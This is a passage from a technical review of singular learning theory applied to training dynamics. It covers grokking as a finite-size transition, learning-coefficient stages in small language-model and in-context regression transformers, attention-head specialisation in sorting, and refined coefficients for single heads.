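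Cullen and colleagues use a fixed training set, so they don't match training steps to sample size, and they use $\lambda$ only to rank solutions with comparable training loss. The timing of SGD's move between solutions depends on the optimisation. Higher learning rates shortened the delay and lowered the peak of the $\lambda$ estimate. The shorter delay can be explained without geometry, since larger steps can cover the same path in fewer passes through the data.

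Grokking in this account is therefore a fall in complexity at nearly constant loss, unlike the standard Bayesian transition, in which more data favour a more complex solution. Batch noise or weight decay might cause such a fall, but these runs had both, so the results can't distinguish between them.

### Phase transitions in the physicist's sense

The term "phase transition" has a different meaning in each of these experiments:

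| Setting | What varies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Bayesian | Number of examples | The ranking of two regions by posterior mass |
| Polygons, dynamical | Training steps | The critical point that SGD is near |
| Forum replication | Training steps | The effective rank of the weight matrix |
| Grokking as a change of basin | Training steps, with fixed data | The low-loss region that SGD occupies |
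| Finite-size test of grokking | Share of the data used for training | The final representation, more sharply in larger systems |

The last row gives the physicist's sense of "phase transition", a change that becomes perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Every finite system gives a smooth curve, so a steep curve at one size is not enough to establish a phase transition. Physicists instead compare several sizes and check whether the change sharpens as a true transition requires.

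Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to small transformers trained on modular addition. They used the prime $p$ as the system size and varied the fraction of pairs in the training set. More data drives the change, so in that respect it is closer to the Bayesian transition than to the others. But they trained the networks with AdamW and did not estimate learning coefficients.

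Their measure of order describes the network's internal activity on unseen inputs:

$$m=\log\frac{\text{variance in the five strongest directions}}{\text{variance in all other directions}}.$$

This measure is low when the activity spreads over many directions and high when a few dominate. The measurements, taken at the end of training, covered 13 primes between 53 and 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. As $p$ grew, the change from low to high became steeper but stayed near the same training fraction. Using the three strongest directions gave the same result, but using ten weakened the contrast.

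For a stricter test, they calculated

$$U=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets denote averages over seeds. At a true transition, the curves of $U$ for different sizes should cross at almost the same training fraction. They crossed near 0.39. In a follow-up with primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, they crossed near 0.42, and the spread of the crossings shrank from 0.057 to 0.019.

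Bi and colleagues then looked at how much $m$ varied between seeds. The peak of this variation should keep growing with the size of the system at a true transition, but level off in a smooth change. A power law fitted the peaks better than a curve that levels off. If each prime contributes one peak, their reported scores imply that the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first experiment and about 16 times in the follow-up.

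These results do not establish the type of transition. In a first-order transition, unlike a continuous one, two states coexist at the boundary, as ice and water do at the melting point. At the two largest primes, $U$ fell below zero, which can be a sign of coexistence, but the networks trained from the 50 seeds formed a single group instead of separating into ordered and disordered ones.

The result is stronger evidence than a steep curve from one network, but its range is narrow. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and the analysis rules out only one simple form of smooth change. The transformer also stayed the same size while the task grew. Training stopped after at most 40,000 steps, and some networks near the boundary might have generalised with more. Longer runs at the largest primes would show whether the time limit explains part of the boundary.

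## Stages in a small language model

Chen and colleagues knew many of the autoencoder's solutions before they watched it train. Nobody has a comparable list of solutions for a transformer trained on ordinary text, so Hoogland and colleagues first located stage boundaries from the estimated learning coefficient alone, then looked for changes in the model's predictions and attention heads at about the same times.

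### The model and its checkpoints

The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. About 84% of its 3,355,016 parameters belong to the tables that convert tokens and positions into vectors and convert the final vectors into predictions. The attention heads have about half a million parameters. The vocabulary is a version of GPT-2's, cut from 50,000 tokens to 5,000.

The model was trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Each batch contained 100 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 5 billion tokens, with no passage repeated. The optimiser was AdamW, with weight decay and a constant learning rate.

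Hoogland and colleagues saved the weights every 10 steps and used one checkpoint per 100 steps for most of their analysis. They ran 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps for each estimate, using text the model had not trained on, so the estimates do not reflect a shortage of training data.

### From a curve to stage boundaries

The estimates are noisy, so the slope between neighbouring checkpoints is unreliable. The procedure for finding boundaries therefore starts by smoothing:

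1. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points, to the estimates.
2. Compute the slope of the smooth curve against the logarithm of the training step.
3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero. Also mark one where the slope comes closest to zero without reaching it, provided its size is below a chosen tolerance.

The tolerance is there to catch shoulders, where a rising curve levels off and then rises again without turning down. Marking only the flattest point of each shoulder prevents a long flat stretch from producing several adjacent boundaries.

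The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether the researcher differentiates with respect to the training step or its logarithm. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further judgement.

Using the logarithm of training time compensates for the slower pace of change late in training. The estimate rose four times as fast per thousand steps in the second stage as in the fourth, but the two rates were almost equal per unit of log time, at about 11 and 12. A single tolerance can therefore be applied more evenly to early and late shoulders on the logarithmic scale. The choice of scale can't move a peak or a trough, because the slope is zero there on either scale.

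In this model, the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps are a peak and a trough in the estimate. They don't depend on the tolerance, but heavier smoothing could erase them because the estimate falls only slightly between them. The estimate rises overall on both sides of the boundaries at 900 and 17,000 steps, so those boundaries may depend on the tolerance.

### The five stages

The procedure divides training into five stages, labelled LM1 to LM5.

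| Stage | Steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in estimate | Main change identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads, in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

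**LM1.** A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. If a model used only the current token, its best prediction would be the frequency with which each token follows it. The bigram score is the average cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's actual predictions. Its minimum possible value is the entropy of the frequencies, which a model reaches only by reproducing them exactly. The score was lowest around step 900, at only 0.3 nats above that minimum. It was higher afterwards, as one would expect once a model starts to use earlier tokens and its predictions move away from the bigram frequencies.

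The model's vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so each bigram is more common than it would be with 50,000. Hoogland and colleagues think this may have made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent.

**LM2.** An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens. The test of whether the model had learned common n-grams was its loss on the last token of ordinary text cut to $n$ tokens, divided by its loss on the last token of a fixed set of common n-grams. This ratio rises if the model improves faster on common n-grams than on text in general. The ratio rose greatly during LM2 for n-grams of three and four tokens.

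Predicting the end of a three-token phrase requires information about which token came before the current one, so the model needs to use position. This was tested by setting the vectors that encode position to zero and measuring the loss again. During LM2, the altered model's loss diverged from the intact model's.

The induction circuit also began to form in this stage. Some first-layer heads started to attend more to the previous token. The heads that would later form the circuit began to compose, meaning that the earlier heads wrote their output into directions that the later heads read from. This connection appeared in the weights before the circuit measurably affected attention patterns or predictions.

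**LM3.** The previous-token matching score is the weight that a head gives to the token immediately before the current one. This score rose during both LM3 and LM4 for the two first-layer heads that end up in the induction circuit, so the boundary between the stages, at 8,500 steps, falls in the middle of the rise.

In LM3, the estimated coefficient fell along with the loss. This doesn't fit the standard Bayesian transition, in which the coefficient rises as the loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may have caused the coefficient to fall, but they did not work out the mechanism.

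The fall in the estimate is also small enough to be an artefact of the loss gradient. According to Cai's formula for a purely linear loss, the gradient lowers the estimate by about 4.7 times its squared length at the sampler settings used here. An increase in that length from near zero to 0.58 would account for the entire fall. Measuring the gradient of the average loss at the checkpoints around LM3 would show whether this explanation is realistic.

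**LM4.** During this stage, the prefix-matching score rose for two second-layer heads. When a token occurs for the second time, this score measures how much attention a head gives to the token that followed the first occurrence, which is the one an induction head should copy. At the same time, the model began to learn in context, as measured by the difference in loss between late and early positions in a text, a measure Olsson and colleagues had also used.

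LM4 runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens. This is earlier than the transition Olsson and colleagues described, but their models and training settings were different, so there is no reason to expect the same timing.

**LM5.** The last stage covers two-thirds of training. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in it, but the loss still fell by 0.34 nats, almost as much as in LM4. The model must have kept learning things that did not show up in the coefficient or the other measures. Hoogland and colleagues say they expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus.

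During training, the two-layer model went through its first four stages in an order similar to the one earlier researchers found by comparing finished models of different depths. A transformer with no attention layers can learn only bigram statistics. With one attention layer, it can also learn skip-trigrams, which predict the next token from the current token and an earlier one. Induction circuits need two layers.

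### Five seeds and a one-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues trained the same architecture with five random seeds, using fewer chains for the extra estimates to save computation. The first four stages, including LM3, appeared in every run. LM3 is therefore unlikely to be a random fluctuation in one run, though a systematic bias in the sampler could also recur across runs. In three of the five runs, the procedure divided the last stretch of training further, which gave two additional stages.

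These repeated runs are stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for its interpretation, because the detailed analysis of heads and n-grams comes from one run. No known change in behaviour corresponds to the extra stages late in training.

They also trained a one-layer model with 3,091,336 parameters. It can't form an induction circuit, so it serves as a control for the later stages. Its early development was much the same as the two-layer model's. At step 900, its bigram score reached a minimum, it began to benefit noticeably from positional information, and its predictions of common n-grams suddenly started to improve. The two models shared a vocabulary and text source, so the matching timing may just reflect how long it takes to learn bigram statistics under these conditions.

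The coefficient behaved differently in the one-layer model. Its estimate appeared to fall between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 was the *second* boundary. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why the estimate appeared to fall.

The same change in behaviour came at the end of a rise in the estimate in one model and at the end of a fall in the other, so the direction of the curve does not show what the network is learning. In both models, a fall in the estimate came before a bump in the loss, so this pattern is not a sign that an induction circuit is forming.

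### What a match in time can establish

The case for meaningful stages rests on the coefficient leveling off at about the same step as something else changes. But with only a few boundaries and many things to measure, some matches will occur by chance.

A rough calculation shows that a turning point can easily fall near a stage boundary by chance. Suppose a measure unrelated to the coefficient has one turning point, equally likely to fall anywhere in log time between steps 100 and 50,000. The chance that it falls within 10% of one of the four boundaries is about 13%. With ten such independent measures, the chance that at least one does so is about 75%.

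The matches in the language model are harder to dismiss because the measures were not found by searching through arbitrary candidates. Bigram statistics and induction heads were obvious things to look for after the work of Olsson and colleagues. Several of the measures changed near the expected boundaries, and in a sensible order, since an induction head is of little use before a previous-token head exists. But the match is loose. The published paper describes the stages as having "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour, and some changes, such as the growth of previous-token attention, run across two or three stages.

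The comparison is also lenient. Researchers can dismiss a known event that doesn't appear on the curve as too small to register, and they can treat a boundary with no known event, as with LM5 and the extra stages in the repeated runs, as not yet explained. Neither mismatch would count against the method unless researchers said beforehand which events should be large enough to appear.

The five seeds could provide a stricter test. Using rules fixed in advance, one could record the step at which each measure changes fastest in each run, then check whether the stage boundaries shift from seed to seed along with those steps. One could also derive boundaries from the loss curve by the same procedure and check whether they match the changes equally well. If they did, the coefficient would add little to detecting stages in this model, although it might still help explain the changes.

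### From "drives" to "and"

Even a perfect match would not settle the direction of cause between structure and degeneracy, since either direction would give the same curves. Structure almost automatically has some effect on degeneracy, because when a head starts to contribute to the predictions, changing its weights starts to raise the loss, and so the coefficient rises. The more ambitious idea is that degeneracy affects which structures training produces, and when.

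The claims in successive versions of this work reflect this difficulty. The forum post *Stagewise development in neural networks*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, said that in-context learning emerges in "discrete, interpretable developmental stages". *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, a workshop paper on the language model by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, also described the stages as discrete and gave the geometry of the landscape a "crucial role". A later preprint was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Hoogland and colleagues replaced "Drives" with "and" in the title of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

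The new title fits the evidence better, and the discussion in the published version leaves the question of a causal connection to future work. None of the language experiments changed the landscape's degeneracy to test whether development would change too.

An experiment that changes only the degeneracy is hard to design. Researchers could replace each weight in part of the network with a product of two weights, which changes the degeneracy without changing the functions the network can represent. But this also changes the gradients, so a difference in training would not show which change was responsible. Intervening on the structure is easier. If researchers blocked the induction circuit during training and the coefficient no longer rose in LM4, they would know that the circuit causes the rise. This would support using the coefficient as a measurement, but it would not show that degeneracy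 influences SGD.

### Gradual parts and a sudden total

Researchers have already intervened on the induction circuit in this way, though without estimating learning coefficients. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* introduced a technique called clamping, which lets experimenters set chosen activations throughout training and watch how the rest of the circuit develops. Earlier studies had mostly measured saved checkpoints, which gives only correlational evidence.

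Like the language model, the network was a two-layer attention-only transformer, but its only task was to recall the label an image had been given earlier in the input. Using clamping, the researchers found three subcircuits that each developed smoothly, and they suggest that the interaction between them produced the sudden drop in loss. One subcircuit copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had often assumed was easy to learn.

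An interaction can have this effect if, for example, performance is the product of the strengths of three parts, each growing steadily from 0 to 1. When all three are at half strength, performance is 12.5% of its final value. At 80% strength it is 51%, and at 95% it is 86%. Performance stays low for the first half of the parts' growth and then rises steeply, even though each part keeps growing at the same rate.

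The induction heads, by contrast, contribute additively, and many of them are redundant. The strongest of the eight second-layer heads reached about 98% accuracy on its own, and the other seven together did about as well. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference. Any single head could also learn the task when the researchers disabled the others from the start, but the drop in loss then came later. Barez and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to the combined effect of many heads, but this explanation is incomplete because a sum of gradual curves is itself gradual.

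The language model's induction circuit may have developed in a similar way. Its heads began to compose in LM2, previous-token attention grew from LM2 to LM4, and in-context learning appeared in LM4. A boundary in the whole network's curve therefore need not mark when any component started or stopped changing. A single number for all 3.4 million parameters can't show whether one component changed abruptly or several changed slowly and interacted, which is a reason to measure heads separately.

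A model can also make progress during a plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied transformers, mostly shallow ones, on algorithmic tasks where performance stays flat for a long time and then improves sharply. During the flat period, the models had often already formed an interpretable partial solution. Their outputs were also highly repetitive, and the internal vectors for different tokens became nearly parallel. These plateaus are in performance, not in the learning coefficient, but a flat curve for either one shows only that the measured quantity is steady.

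*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) examines how a transformer learns to predict line breaks, a task for which it develops an internal count of characters. Removing the part of the activations that holds this count has no effect early in training, but it damages the predictions more and more as the representation forms. The study also finds signs that the network is escaping from a saddle, including a direction in which the loss temporarily curves downwards. Smaller initial weights delay the transition, as saddle-to-saddle theory predicts.

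Making the same change to the language model's starting weights would be informative. If smaller weights delayed the boundaries at 8,500 and 17,000 steps without changing the order of the stages, saddle-to-saddle dynamics would be a serious candidate for the cause of LM4. They would still not explain the fall in LM3.

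## Stages in transformers that learn regression from examples

Hoogland and colleagues also studied in-context linear regression, a task whose best possible predictor is known. This makes it possible to tell how close the model came to that predictor at each stage, which can't be done for the language model because nobody knows the best possible predictor of ordinary text. In the regression task, the estimated local learning coefficient rose and then fell a long way, which the standard Bayesian transition does not explain.

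### The task and its best predictor

Each input is a list of examples $(x_1,y_1),(x_2,y_2),\dots$ that follow one hidden linear rule. The rule is a vector $t$, called the task, and

$$y_k=t\cdot x_k+\text{noise}.$$

The entries of $t$ and $x_k$ come from standard Gaussians, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2=0.125$. At each position, the transformer receives the earlier pairs and the new $x_k$, and predicts $y_k$. The loss is the squared error averaged over positions. Every input has a new task, so the model can't store the answer in its weights and has to infer the rule from the examples.

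With a Gaussian distribution of tasks, the best prediction comes from ridge regression, which estimates the task as

$$\hat t=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

The rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, and $Y$ lists the earlier outputs. The $\sigma^2$ term pulls the estimate towards zero when there is little evidence. In one dimension, a single example with $x=1$ and $y=0.9$ gives $\hat t=0.9/1.125=0.8$. With no examples, the best estimate is zero.

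### Five stages, two of them falling

The model has about 50,000 parameters and, unlike the language model, includes MLP blocks. It trained for 500,000 steps. The procedure that divided the language model's training into stages found five stages here too.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimate | Main change identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Prediction without context |
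| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Less robust to large inputs, weights collapse |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, with the collapse spreading |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

In LR1 the model learned to predict roughly zero for every input, which is the best prediction it can make without using the examples. The mean square of its predictions fell to a minimum of 0.1, below the noise variance, just after the stage ended. Other runs used a fixed set of tasks whose average is not exactly zero. Those models' predictions came closer to those of the average task than to zero, which supports the interpretation that the models first learned the best prediction available without the examples. Similarly, in LM1 the language model first learned the best prediction from the current token alone.

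Most of the fall in loss came during LR2, when the model began to use the examples. Near the end of this stage, the vectors that encode tokens and positions began to occupy fewer dimensions, and several attention heads settled into patterns that no longer depended on the input.

In LR3 and LR4 the model kept improving on typical inputs but became worse at learning from examples with unusually large $x_k$. Its layer normalisation modules also changed. These modules rescale the vector at each position to a standard size, then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. In the last one, a large fraction of these weights went to zero, as did the weights that compute the prediction from the same coordinates, so the prediction came to depend on only a handful of coordinates. During LR4, weights also went to zero in earlier layer normalisation modules, especially the one before the first attention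 block.

All five stages appeared in each of five training runs with different seeds, and the curves varied very little. The runs agreed more closely than those of the language model, whose late stages differed. The rise in LR5 is doubtful because it was only 3.56, less than the average standard deviation of 4.2 that Hoogland and colleagues found when they repeated the estimate with different sampling noise. The fall in LR4 was about ten times that standard deviation.

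The first two boundaries are also clearly visible in the loss curve, so the coefficient mainly adds the boundaries at 126,000 and 320,000 steps. The estimate fell overall in the stretches on either side of the 126,000-step boundary, so that boundary may depend on the procedure's tolerance for detecting shoulders.

### The Hessian gives a different picture

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in this model. These curvature measures rose with the coefficient early in LR2, but from about step 20,000 they fell while the coefficient kept rising. The curvature measures and the coefficient all fell early in LR3, before the curvature measures began to rise again at about step 120,000. The curvature measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries.

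The curves also differ on a real transformer, which confirms that curvature is a poor substitute for the coefficient, as the hand-worked losses suggested. This doesn't show that the coefficient finds the right boundaries. The boundaries were defined using the coefficient, so any other measure would probably look worse by this test. A fairer comparison would score both measures against changes in behaviour, such as the step at which in-context learning improves fastest. The turn in curvature at 20,000 steps might also mark a real change that the coefficient doesn't detect.

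### From a general rule to memorised tasks

The first regression experiment has one best predictor throughout. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, made two predictors compete by drawing the training tasks from a fixed list of $M$ vectors. A model can then do better than ridge regression by memorising the list. Given the earlier examples, the best estimate is a weighted average of the listed tasks,

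$$\hat t=\frac{\sum_m a_m t_m}{\sum_m a_m},\qquad a_m=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j-t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

The discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, called the "specialised predictor" here, gives the most weight to tasks that fit the examples.

Suppose the list contains only the slopes $1$ and $-0.5$. After the example $x=1$, $y=0.9$, the slope $1$ fits so much better that the specialised predictor's estimate is almost exactly 1, while ridge regression estimates 0.8. But if the true slope is $0.2$, ridge regression approaches it as examples accumulate, whereas the specialised predictor settles on $-0.5$, the nearest listed slope. As the list grows, the specialised predictor's estimates approach those of ridge regression, so there is less to gain from memorising the list.

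In earlier work, Raventós and colleagues (2023) showed that transformers approximate the specialised predictor when trained on few tasks and ridge regression when trained on many. Panwar and colleagues (2024) showed that, for intermediate numbers of tasks, the error on new tasks falls and then rises during training.

Carroll and colleagues explain this pattern with the free energy formula. They treat ridge regression and the specialised predictor as two solutions in the loss landscape, each with its own loss and $\lambda$. They expect the specialised solution to become more complex as it has more tasks to store.

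| Number of tasks | Specialised solution compared with ridge | Expected path | Observed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower $\lambda$ | Straight to specialised | As expected up to 4 tasks, with a partial detour at 6 and 8 |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher $\lambda$ | Ridge first, then specialised | As expected for 16 to 128 tasks |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher $\lambda$ | Ridge until training ends | As expected from 362 tasks upwards |

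The experiment used two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, eight-dimensional tasks and up to 16 examples per input. Each model started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps on between 1 and 32,768 tasks, or on an unlimited supply. The models trained on 182 and 256 tasks finished between the two predictors, with their loss still falling slowly.

To compare whole training runs, Carroll and colleagues recorded every model's predictions on the same 512 inputs throughout training and found the two main directions in which these predictions varied. One direction roughly separated ridge regression from the specialised predictor. Models trained on more tasks moved further towards ridge regression before turning towards the specialised predictor. Such plots can mislead, because even a random walk produces smooth curves with turning points. Carroll and colleagues trust this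 turn only because the error on new tasks changed direction at the same time.

### How well the dependence on task number held

The explanation predicts that the gap in loss between the two predictors shrinks as $M$ grows, and direct calculation from the formulas confirmed this. It also predicts that the switch comes later as $M$ grows. The error on new tasks did reach its lowest point later with more tasks, at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, 3,200 with 32, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

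These delays are hard to compare with the Bayesian formula because the learning rate rose steadily from zero over the first 50,000 steps. The turning point came about 6 times later with 128 tasks than with 16 when measured in steps, but about 33 times later when measured by the cumulative learning rate. Specialising also reduces the loss by less when the gap in loss is smaller, so gradient descent could produce a delay without any effect of degeneracy.

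The estimated coefficients provide a more specific test. Among the models that ended near the specialised predictor, the estimate rose with $M$ and passed the value for ridge regression around the $M$ at which the detours began, as the theory requires. Above 32 tasks, however, it unexpectedly levelled off, even though there were more tasks to memorise. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the transformers may have learned only an incomplete version of the specialised predictor. With 362 or more tasks, no model reached the specialised solution, so the researchers could not estimate its coefficient where the theory requires it to be largest.

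A plateau in $\lambda$ is consistent with the explanation, because the critical sample size depends on $\Delta\lambda/\Delta L$ and the falling $\Delta L$ can delay the switch by itself. But with the plateau, the evidence supports growing complexity only up to 32 tasks.

Even that part of the curve is uncertain, because the sampling chains for the fully trained models with few tasks had not settled. If the sampled losses were still climbing, those estimates are too low and exaggerate the rise with $M$. The comparison with ridge regression also uses the coefficient of a model trained on unlimited tasks. Strictly, the formula applies to two solutions on the same data distribution, and ridge regression could have a different coefficient when the data contain only $M$ tasks.

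Estimates of the coefficient during training gave mixed support. For some of the smaller intermediate values of $M$, the coefficient spiked at about the time the error on new tasks began to rise, which fits a move from a simpler solution to a more complex one. For larger intermediate values, the spike was weak or absent. The coefficient also fell late in training at every $M$, and in these runs the fall came close in time to the expected rise and may have hidden it.

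The clearest disagreement with the Bayesian account concerns the upper limit. For any finite $M$, the specialised predictor has lower loss, so with enough data the posterior must eventually prefer it if the network can represent it well enough. Above the threshold, the transformers stayed with ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations:

- The network may be too small to store so many tasks. Smaller architectures did have slightly lower thresholds.
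- Training may have been too short. But near the threshold, the error on new tasks was lowest at around step 30,000, long before the end.
- The network may lose its ability to reorganise. The threshold lies very roughly where the switch would coincide with the late fall in the coefficient, and a collapse of weights at that point could make further change difficult.
- SGD may simply not follow the Bayesian rule here.

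They reach no conclusion. Training a model with 362 tasks from a specialised starting point would help to separate these possibilities. If the model stayed specialised and had a lower loss than ridge regression, the network would have enough capacity, and the difficulty would be in reaching the specialised solution.

### Attention heads that divide the work

The mechanism behind a falling coefficient is easier to see in a smaller example, sorting. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer attention-only transformer with two heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The input contains the unsorted list, a separator and the sorted numbers so far. To find the next number, a head attends most strongly to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copies it to the output.

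In the first stage of training, about a hundred steps long, the loss dropped and the estimated coefficient rose steeply. Both then levelled off. At this point the two heads copied many of the same numbers. In the next stage, one head came to handle some intervals of the number range and the other came to handle the rest. The loss fell further, and the coefficient fell too.

When the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the lists was 2.2 instead of 4.7, training continued to a fourth stage. One head copied a shrinking share of the range until the other copied all of it. The first head then started to reduce the output for the numbers it attended to. Disabling this head didn't change the accuracy but slightly raised the loss, because the model became less confident in its correct answers. The coefficient fell as the first head's share shrank and reached its minimum when suppression began.

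The heads' roles depended on the variance of the gaps as well as their average. In one series of datasets with an average gap of about 5, one head did nearly all the sorting when the variance was below about 7. The second head suppressed copying at variances between about 7.6 and 10.5, and the two heads divided the range between them at variances of 10.8 and above.

Urdshals and Urdshals ran several variations that bear on why the coefficient fell:

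| Variation | Do the heads divide the range? | Estimated coefficient | Rank of the attention circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard two-head model | Yes | Falls | Falls |
| No weight decay | Yes, less cleanly | Falls considerably | No fall |
| One head | Impossible | Falls slightly | Falls |
| Some neighbours swapped in the sorted lists | No | No fall | Falls |

The rank is the number of independent directions the circuits use. Either the rank or the coefficient can fall without the other. The falls in the coefficient follow the division of labour much more closely than they follow the rank, but the coefficient also falls slightly in the one-head model, so something else contributes too.

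Urdshals and Urdshals attribute the division to a natural preference for simpler solutions. Their evidence isn't enough to show this, because the loss also fell as the heads divided the range. SGD could have reached this solution just because it sorts better, with the lower coefficient as a by-product.

The stages are also less objective than those of the regression model. Urdshals and Urdshals placed the boundaries partly by eye, using the patterns in the attention heads. They note that placing boundaries only at peaks and troughs of the measures would have left out the stage with overlapping heads. In a three-head model, one head switched to suppression at around step 5,900 without a visible change in the coefficient, although the error on closely spaced lists dropped. They checked only three seeds for the standard model. They also used different sampler settings for different variations,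 so the sizes of the falls are not comparable across the table.

### Why would the coefficient fall?

Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the stages in which the estimate falls is an open theoretical problem. The free energy formula favours the outcome of LR3 and LR4, since both the loss and the estimate fell. It is harder to explain why the model was in the more complex region to begin with.

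From the end of LR2 to the end of LR4, the loss fell by 0.12 and the estimate by 56.4. If we put these numbers straight into the formula, the later solution has lower free energy at every sample size. At $n=1{,}000$ its advantage is

$$1{,}000\times0.12+56.4\times\log1{,}000\approx510.$$

A Bayesian learner would therefore have skipped the earlier solution unless the constant terms favoured it by more than 510. A Gaussian prior is unlikely to supply that difference, because it favours small weights and many weights have gone to zero in the later solution.

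SGD can reach a complex solution before a simpler one, but something must then move it to the simpler one. Weight decay is not necessary for this, because the late fall in the learning coefficient appeared in all of Carroll and colleagues' models, which trained without weight decay, and the sorting model's coefficient also fell without it. Batch noise is a possible cause. Larsson's theorem describes a drift towards lower $\lambda$, but for uniform noise and a loss that stays at its minimum. Here the loss was still falling, so the ordinary gradient could have caused some or all of the change.

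The collapse of weights explains how the estimate could fall, but not why the weights collapsed. Suppose a coordinate contributes $gah$ to the prediction, where $h$ is a signal from earlier layers, $g$ is the layer-normalisation weight and $a$ is the weight that reads the coordinate. If $g$ and $a$ are both zero, a small change to either one alone has no effect. Weights in earlier layers that write only to this coordinate also lose their effect. If ten such weights carry independent signals, the exact learning coefficient for this part of the network can drop from 5, when all ten signals have to be right, to $\tfrac12$, when the part should contribute nothing.

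The estimate can also drop when the exact coefficient does not. With a single fixed signal, the loss is proportional to $(ga-1)^2$ while the coordinate is in use and to $(ga)^2$ after the collapse, and both losses have $\lambda=\tfrac12$. But if $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 67, which is one reading of the settings Hoogland and colleagues list, perfect sampling gives an estimate of about 0.40 at $g=a=1$ and only 0.01 at $g=a=0$. Part of the measured drop may therefore come from the scale at which the sampler explores the landscape.

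Hoogland and colleagues conjecture only that the collapse explains part of the fall. No quadratic direction contributes more than $\tfrac12$, so a fall of 56.4 corresponds to the loss of at least 113 such directions. To account for the whole fall, the collapse would have to affect many weights outside the normalisation modules. The timing doesn't match perfectly either, because the vectors for tokens and positions began to collapse near the end of LR2, before the fall.

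A growing gradient could also lower the estimate, as in LM3. To explain the drop here, the gradient's length would have to rise from near zero to between 0.4 and 0.9, depending on which of two inconsistent values for $n\beta$ was used. That seems unlikely for a run whose loss fell by only 0.05 during the 194,000 steps of LR4, but measuring the gradient at those checkpoints would show whether it happened.

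The collapse does not explain every fall in the coefficient either. Carroll and colleagues suspect that it caused the late fall in their models, but they did not examine the weights. In the sorting model, the coefficient fell when the heads stopped duplicating each other's work, and perhaps because they stopped. The small fall in LM3 might have a similar cause if it came from interaction between heads.

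## Measuring single attention heads and layers

Researchers can measure a single attention head throughout training by varying only that head's weights and holding all the others fixed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for all 16 heads of the two-layer language model from the stage experiments. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared such measurements with a circuit they had found by other means in the Pythia-1B model.

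### Restricting the weights, the data or both

Write the parameters as $w=(u,v)$, where $v$ holds the weights of the chosen component and $u$ holds the rest. Let $L'$ be the population loss on some data distribution, which need not be the training distribution. At a checkpoint $(u^*,v^*)$, define

$$V(\varepsilon)=\text{volume of }\{\,v\text{ near }v^*: L'(u^*,v)-L'(u^*,v^*)<\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The refined learning coefficient is the exponent at which this volume shrinks. It is weight-refined if only one component varies, data-refined if the data differ from the training data, and it can be both. The sampler estimates it by updating only $v$ and drawing batches from the chosen data.

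The coefficients of the parts need not add up to the coefficient of the whole. Suppose one head has a single weight $u$, another has a single weight $v$, and the loss is $(u+v)^2$. Each head alone has a coefficient of $\tfrac12$, and the two together also have a coefficient of $\tfrac12$, because the loss depends only on the sum of their weights. Ji and colleagues also give an example in which the coefficient of the whole is larger than the sum of its parts. Let the output be $a+b-ab$, with the correct output 1 and trained values $a=b=1$. If $b$ stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever $a$ is, and the same holds with $a$ and $b$ swapped, so each weight alone has a coefficient of zero. If both vary, the loss is $(a-1)^2(b-1)^2$, which is zero along two crossing lines and has $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Two components that can replace each other may therefore both look irrelevant when measured separately.

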